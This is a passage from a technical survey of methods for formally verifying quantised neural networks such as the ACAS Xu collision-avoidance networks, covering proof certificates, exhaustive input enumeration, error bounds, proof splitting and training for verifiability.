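George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, built a framework for neural networks in Lean around this idea. The same definition of a network serves for training, running and verifying it, so a proof cannot accidentally be about a different version. For certificates from outside tools, the theorem to aim for has the form "if the checker accepts certificate C for network G and property Φ, then Φ holds for G". TorchLean's *Verification*, the chapter of its guide on this subject, separates what Lean has proved from what it checks each time and what users must assume:

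| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds for supported networks | proved sound |
| Linear bounds from α,β-CROWN, with their slopes | Lean recomputes every step |
| Active and inactive units in one branch | Lean compares them with the unit's range |
| The search that chooses and prunes branches | outside the formal part |
| Lean's built-in floating-point numbers and graphics-card code | assumed |

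The checker accepts a unit as active only if the unit's range in that branch is never negative. This works well for splits on the inputs, because a smaller box gives narrower ranges. A split on a hidden unit assumes that the unit is active, but the unit's range may still include negative values. In either case, accepting a certificate settles only one branch. A proof of an ACAS Xu property would also need a theorem that the branches cover the whole region, like the one in the Imandra checker.

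The largest networks that TorchLean checked appear to be those from MNIST-FC, a competition benchmark of digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs. George and colleagues ran 30 instances:

| Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| Linear bounds in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| Linear bounds in Lean, with adjusted slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a processor | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |

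TorchLean can therefore handle networks with far more inputs than ACAS Xu has, but without splitting, its bounds are too loose for most of these instances. ACAS Xu properties have larger input regions and usually need many splits. George and colleagues describe the Lean results as verified by Lean, but the runs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which its kernel cannot reason about. The results therefore still depend on the assumption that rounding errors do not invalidate the bounds.

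TorchLean can avoid this assumption by using its own definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, written out bit by bit in Lean, but this is much slower. One stage of a search for a safe controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long. A checker for a quantised network would not have to imitate floating-point hardware, because Lean calculates with integers exactly.

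### What changes for integers

A Farkas certificate proves that no real numbers satisfy a list of linear conditions. It remains sound for a quantised network, because integers are real numbers. The rounding step also fits the format, because its condition is linear: 128z ≤ t ≤ 128z + 127, where t is the unit's sum and z is its rounded output.

A Farkas certificate cannot show that linear conditions have no integer solution if they have a real one. Suppose t is 1,450, so the unit's output z is 11. The next layer multiplies z by 90, and a counterexample would need a product of at least 1,000. The actual product is 990, so there is no counterexample. But the linear conditions also allow z = 11.2, which gives 1,008. No multipliers can rule out 11.2, because it meets every condition except being a whole number.

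Another split solves the problem. Because z is an integer, it is either at most 11 or at least 12. If it is at most 11, the product is at most 990. If it is at least 12, t is at least 1,536, which contradicts 1,450. Both branches have ordinary Farkas certificates.

The Imandra checker already allows splits on a single variable, but the two branches have to meet at the same number, such as z ≤ 11 and z ≥ 11, so the false solution z = 11.2 still satisfies the upper branch. A version for integers would split into z ≤ 11 and z ≥ 12, and the theorem that the branches cover every case would use the fact that no integer lies between 11 and 12. This is a small change to the proof of the checker. Certificate size is a bigger concern, because an ACAS Xu network rounds 300 values and each may need several splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes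 that the number of splits already determines most of the proof size for real-valued networks.

Reflection with interval bounds adapts more easily. Rounding down and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the function B can apply them to both ends of a range. The general theorem needs one more case for each of these steps, and the ends of every range stay integers. But interval bounds are often too loose, with or without rounding.

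### A proof format for one-bit networks

Binarised networks, in which every unit outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1, already have their own proof format. Each unit outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs have the right value, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary SAT solver needs many clauses to express this, and a network with a few hundred units can require millions. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues changed both the solver and the proof format to treat each unit as a single rule.

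Their example is a unit that outputs x₄ = 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. Suppose the solver already has x₄ = 0. It can then infer that x₁ and x₃ are not both 1, and it records this as one proof step, together with the unit that justifies it. To check the step, the checker assumes that both are 1, counts two true statements, and finds a contradiction with x₄ = 0. The checker does not need to translate the unit into clauses.

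They tested the method on 125 true robustness properties, with a time limit of 500 seconds:

| Solver and checker | How they represent a unit | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr | many clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat with VeriPB | linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| The new solver and checker | one counting rule | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved almost every instance, but VeriPB finished checking only about half of the proofs in time, so the proof format matters as much as the solver. bv_decide also uses CaDiCaL, so CaDiCaL's result is a reason to be cautious about translating a whole network into clauses, although binarised networks are much simpler than eight-bit ones.

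The new checker also requires less trust than a compiled Lean program. Its proof of correctness extends down to the machine code because it uses CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. During development, certification exposed a bug in the new solver that Yang and colleagues say would have been difficult to find through ordinary testing. The solver had to omit a few shortcuts that the proof format could not express.

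An eight-bit ACAS Xu network would need a rule that also covers weights, rounding and clamping. One possible proof step would give a range for each input to a unit and the resulting range for its output. A checker could confirm this step with two multiplications per weight. By contrast, encoding just the additions takes 22,400 clauses for a unit with 50 inputs and 32-bit sums.

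## How can the problem be made smaller?

An eight-bit ACAS Xu network rounds 300 values between its inputs and its scores, however good the checker is. One can shrink the problem by running the network on every possible input, carrying over a proof from the real-valued network, cutting the proof into pieces, or training a network that is easier to verify. Each method has a drawback, usually a loss of precision or a change to the network.

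### Run the network on every input

Five eight-bit inputs have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹². If a program runs the network on every combination in a property's region and finds no violation, the property holds. Rounding and clamping cause no difficulty because the program executes them directly.

At a billion runs per second, the full list takes 18 minutes for one network and about 14 hours for all 45. That speed requires 13 trillion multiplications per second, which takes a graphics card or hundreds of processor cores. A proof assistant, at an assumed 1,000 runs per second, would take about 35 years for one network. Even this speed probably requires compiled code, so users would have to trust the compiler, as they do with bv_decide.

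Most properties need only a small part of the list. With eight bits spread evenly over the range of each input, the approximate numbers for one network are:

| Property | Inputs in its region | At a billion runs per second | At 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (full range) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | 35 years |
| 1 | 220 million | 0.2 seconds | 2.5 days |
| 3 | 13,005 | almost instant | 13 seconds |

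Checking Property 1 is therefore feasible even inside a proof assistant, especially since several machines can split the list. But every extra bit per input multiplies the work by 32. At a billion runs per second, the full range takes 13 days with ten bits per input and 37 years with twelve.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* keeps the list of inputs short by rounding each input to the grid of the lookup table that the training data comes from. Jia and Rinard's table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each of the two speeds, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 inputs.

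They could not do this for the published networks, because the original training data is not public for regulatory reasons. They trained two networks of their own on data from an open-source relative of ACAS Xu, and tested property 9:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
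| Time to run all 860,672 inputs | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Time to run the inputs in property 9's region | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal's time for property 9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |

The larger network made ReluVal 275 times slower but only doubled the time for the full list. But ReluVal had the harder task because it considers every real-valued input in the region, while the list has only 60 entries for property 9.

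Those 60 entries appear to leave some cases out. The region's angles θ go down to −0.4 radians, and the nearest grid value to −0.4 is −0.47, which is outside the region. An aircraft at the edge of the region would therefore get the advisory for a grid point that is not among the 60. Including the missing points would bring the list to about 90 and add almost no work, but a formal proof would fail without them.

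The original networks would suit this method well, though only someone who knows the original grid could apply it. Their table had 120 million states after compression, or about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks. At 1,000 runs per second, a proof assistant could go through one network's share in about 45 minutes and settle all the properties for that network at once.

Rounding makes the inputs less precise. With 41 values, neighbouring angles are nine degrees apart, so an intruder 50,000 feet away can appear up to 3,900 feet to the side of its true position. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because the lookup table gave effective advice in earlier simulations that also used the nearest grid point. They did not simulate encounters with their own networks.

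### Prove the real-valued network with room to spare

The specialised verifiers already handle the real-valued networks, and their proofs carry over to a quantised network if the property holds by a wide enough margin. If quantisation changes a score by at most ε throughout the region, the verifier can prove that the real-valued network's score stays at least ε below its limit there, which ensures that the quantised network's score stays within the limit. For property 1, the verifier would show that the real-valued network's "clear of conflict" score is at most 3.9911 − ε instead of 3.9911.

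When a property compares two scores, both can change, in opposite directions. The gap between them then has to be larger than 2ε.

A small network from Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, shows how this can succeed or fail. It computes

y = 0.3 · ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) + 0.7 · ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂).

The inputs are in steps of 1/15, with x₁ from 8/15 to 10/15 and x₂ from 5/15 to 7/15. Over this region, y lies between 0.164 and 0.22. The four-bit version of the network always gives either 0.125 or 0.1875. It is lower than the real-valued network for all nine inputs, by up to 0.067. The simpler of two analyses in the paper proves only that the difference lies between −0.245 and 0.118. Three possible requirements lead to three different results:

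| Requirement | Margin of the real-valued network | Proved error in that direction | Quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at most 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.118 | proved to comply |
| y at most 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.118 | complies, but without a proof |
| y at least 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.245 | violates the requirement |

A tighter error analysis would be enough in the second case, but no analysis can help in the third, because quantisation breaks the property.

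The difficulty with this method is that proved error bounds grow quickly from layer to layer. Let u be the largest rounding error at one unit, and let S be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. If the values in one layer are wrong by at most e, the values in the next are wrong by at most

S · e + u.

This bound ignores the rounding of the weights and assumes that no value reaches the upper clamp. Fifty weights with an average size of 0.2 give S = 10. After six hidden layers and the output layer, the bound is about 1.1 million times u. With seven fractional bits, u is 1/128 and the bound is about 8,680, which is far too large to be useful for a limit of 3.9911. With 32 fractional bits, it falls to 0.0003. Real errors partly cancel, so they are usually much smaller than the bound, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

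Zhang and colleagues' tool, QEBVerif, gets tighter bounds by following the difference between the two networks through the layers instead of bounding each network separately. They quantised all 45 ACAS Xu networks with 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, which makes 180 quantised networks, but ran the main tests only on the first of the 45. They chose five points and let each input vary by a number of eight-bit steps in either direction. For each point, QEBVerif tried to prove five limits on the error, from 0.05 to 0.4. These are its results for eight-bit weights and activations, using the more precise of its two analyses:

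| Steps in each direction | Average width of the error interval | Limits proved, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 18 |
| 13 | 5.84 | 8 |
| 19 | 58.73 | 5 |
| 26 | 209.6 | 5 |

Each analysis took one to two seconds. The method works well for small regions, but as regions grow, the intervals soon become too wide to be useful. In a further test on 16 regions from published ACAS Xu properties, the analysis proved a limit in only one. In the worst region, the error interval was over 30,000 wide.

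Most of that width probably comes from the bounds on the real-valued network. The upper clamp keeps each hidden value of the eight-bit network below 4, while the calculated ranges of the real-valued network can grow without limit. The clamp can also cause genuine errors, because it cuts off any hidden value above 4 that the original network produces.

When the analysis fails, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi. This raised the share of settled cases from 60% to 89% across the ACAS Xu and digit-recognition tests, with a time limit of one hour per case. The ACAS Xu tests covered changes of at most 13 steps. A proof assistant would also need a certificate for Gurobi's answer, which brings back the problem of proofs about whole numbers.

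Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, leave part of the work until the network runs. Their tool, CoMPAQt, uses the network's confidence, which is the gap between its best and second-best scores. For each possible answer, it computes a threshold above which the quantised network is guaranteed to give the same answer as the original. If the confidence is not above the threshold, the system runs the same input through a 12-bit network, then a 16-bit one, and finally the original.

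The combined system always chooses the same advisory as the original network, so any property about the chosen advisory carries over, even if it holds by a tiny margin. Property 1 does not carry over, because it limits a score. However, the aircraft has to store several versions of each network, including the floating-point one. The quantised versions still add up their weighted inputs in floating point, so they are not integer programs.

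The thresholds are conservative. On two tabular datasets and one dataset of handwritten digits, the eight-bit networks agreed with the originals on about 98.8% of test inputs, but the thresholds guaranteed agreement for only 54.7%. With 16 bits, the guarantee covered 99.2%.

For ACAS Xu, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained five small networks to imitate the published ones, with two hidden layers of 25 units instead of six layers of 50. They then simulated 10,000 encounters of 300 seconds each. The combined system followed exactly the same paths as the floating-point networks, at an average cost equivalent to 9.76 bits. Without the thresholds, the quantised networks often went elsewhere:

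| Network | Average path difference |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4,669 feet |
| 12 bits | 18,202 feet |
| 8 bits | 72,104 feet |
| 4 bits | 1,295,527 feet |

These numbers may be sums of the gaps between the two paths over the whole flight. They are probably not distances between two positions, because even at the top speed of 1,200 feet per second, two paths from the same starting point could be at most 720,000 feet apart after 300 seconds. Either way, a few different advisories can lead to a very different path, though not necessarily a dangerous one. In the one encounter that the paper illustrates, the eight-bit networks changed the route but kept the aircraft a safe distance apart, while the four-bit networks brought them within 500 feet of each other.

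Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, establish the error margin before choosing the number of bits. They first prove that a controller remains safe indefinitely even if its outputs are wrong by up to some amount δ. A tool called Daisy then produces fixed-point code whose error is at most δ.

Some controllers have no margin for error. One example is a robot that drives towards a wall and can only move forwards. It is safe as long as it chooses a speed that does not take it past the wall before its next decision. Close to the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any upward error, however small, causes a crash, so more bits cannot fix the problem. Braking earlier doesn't help either, since further errors can still push the robot forwards. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct for a small error, and the proof succeeds.

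Teuber and colleagues also applied their method to two networks for vertical collision avoidance, each close to ACAS Xu in size, with six layers of 45 units. Allowing for errors increased the verification time from 19 to 27 minutes for one network and from 16 to 19 minutes for the other. But Daisy needed 42 bits for every value to stay within the permitted error, and mixing different widths saved only about 5% to 6% of the bits. Such widths are plausible given how rounding errors grow in the worst case. This method can produce an integer network with a safety proof, but not necessarily an efficient eight-bit one.

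### Cut the proof into pieces

A symbolic-execution tactic has trouble with a quantised network partly because the expressions it builds grow with each layer. The tactic can discard them at the end of a layer and keep only a lemma that if the values entering the layer lie within certain ranges, the values leaving it lie within certain other ranges. The next layer then starts with 50 new unknowns. The full proof consists of six lemmas for the hidden layers, one for the scores, and a short argument that joins them.

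Each lemma divides further into statements about single units. The additions for a unit with 50 inputs take 22,400 clauses, compared with 5.8 million for the whole network. A tactic such as bv_decide would therefore have 305 goals of moderate size instead of one enormous one. The end of a layer is also a natural place to split the problem, because rounding already prevents the tactic from combining one layer's formulas with the next.

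The cut loses the connections between units. In the toy network y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), a lemma that gives only the ranges of the two units' outputs, r and s, gives the loose bound y ≤ 2 again. A better lemma adds r + s ≤ 1, which gives y ≤ 1. Proving this lemma takes two cases, a ≥ b and a < b, but later layers don't have to repeat them. Someone still has to find the right connections to keep. A layer of 50 units has 1,225 pairs, and the useful connection may involve more than two units.

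When the rounding is coarse, linear formulas that run through all the layers do not always give tighter bounds than plain ranges. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on each network. When the inputs varied by six steps, the average error interval for eight-bit networks was 0.16 wide with the formulas and 5 with plain ranges. For four-bit networks, it was 150 with the formulas and 0.99 with plain ranges. The formulas have to allow for half a rounding step at every unit, and with so few bits these allowances add up. A lemma could use whichever of the two bounds is tighter.

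One can also split the input region into boxes, as ReluVal does, and prove the property separately for each. This loses no precision as long as the boxes cover the whole region. Full coverage is easy to guarantee for integers. For example, the range 0 to 255 can be split into 0 to 127 and 128 to 255.

Smaller boxes leave fewer units on which the tactic has to fork. If ten units remain undecided in a box and none can reach the upper clamp, at most 1,024 paths remain instead of 2³⁰⁰. Properties that can be satisfied in more than one way also become simpler. Property 3 only requires some advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict", and each box can use a different one, while there may be no single advisory that works across the whole region.

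Splitting a quantised network's input ranges is also guaranteed to finish, whereas the bound in Hjort and Rezine's real-valued example stayed too loose however small the boxes became. With eight-bit inputs, halving each range eight times leaves a single point, for which the interval bounds are exact. In the worst case, the method is therefore equivalent to running the network on every input, but slower.

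Checking boxes of inputs is usually much faster than running the network on each input. Interval bounds for one box take twice as many multiplications as a single run, so a box saves work if it settles more than two inputs. Suppose the boxes for property 1 settle 1,000 inputs each on average. The region then needs 220,000 boxes, plus about as many larger ones that the program tried first and had to split. If the proof assistant can bound 500 boxes per second, half its assumed speed for single runs, this takes about 15 minutes, compared with 2.5 days for running every input. The average of 1,000 is a guess, and boxes near the boundary of a property will be much smaller.

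In the QEBVerif results, reducing the input variation from 26 steps to six in each direction narrowed the average error interval from 210 to 0.16. But covering the original range of 53 values takes five pieces of at most 13 values, so five inputs need 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes. At 1.2 seconds each, the boxes would take about an hour. Boxes elsewhere in the region may also be harder than those at the five chosen points.

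### Choose a network that is easier to verify

These methods all work with fixed weights, but training can also make verification easier. The simplest way is to train a network with fewer units. The small networks of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen have 50 hidden units and 930 parameters, compared with 300 and 13,305 in a published ACAS Xu network. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, ReluVal took 0.6 seconds for the network with 250 hidden units and 171 seconds for the one with 700. The smaller network was less accurate, choosing a different advisory from the one in the table in 3.1% of states, compared with 1.5% for the larger network.

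Pruning removes individual weights. Each removed weight saves a multiplication and an addition, so deleting half the weights would roughly halve a bit-blasted formula. But the number of ReLUs stays the same unless a unit loses all its connections. Julian and colleagues could remove only about 60% of the connections from their original large network, and the small ACAS Xu networks may tolerate less pruning.

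Some pruning has no effect on accuracy. If interval bounds show that a unit is inactive throughout a property's region, the verifier can delete it for that proof. In a quantised network, units that are always active have to stay because they still round their outputs.

Training can also encourage units to keep the same state, for example by penalizing each unit whose range over a small box crosses zero. A tactic then has to fork on fewer units. But the penalty cannot be too strong, because if no unit ever switched, the real-valued network would be a single linear formula, which could not reproduce the curved boundaries between advisories.

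A penalty on large weights would tighten the error bounds. In the earlier calculation, a sum S of 10 multiplied the rounding error by about 1.1 million. If training kept S at 2, the factor would be 126, and seven fractional bits would give an error of at most about 1 instead of 8,680. Keeping S small also restricts how steeply the scores can change, so the network might blur the boundaries where the best advice changes suddenly.

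Engineers can also round values during training so that the network adapts to the rounding. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested this on seven combinations of data, network type and scaling rule. With eight bits, this training raised the average share of test inputs with guaranteed agreement from 66.0% to 74.7%. All of the improvement came from convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, where the share rose from 67.6% to 85.4%. For fully connected networks, the type that ACAS Xu uses, the share fell from 63.9% to 60.5%. Only three of the combinations used fully connected networks, all on the same dataset, so this is weak evidence that the method would not help ACAS Xu.

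The published networks can score any number of inputs, so a new network can learn from those scores without the original table, as the five small ones did. It would also learn the old networks' mistakes, including the one that the counterexample to property 8 revealed. Engineers would have to test the new network's advice in simulated encounters before relying on it, and a proof of its properties would not apply to the 45 networks in the benchmark.
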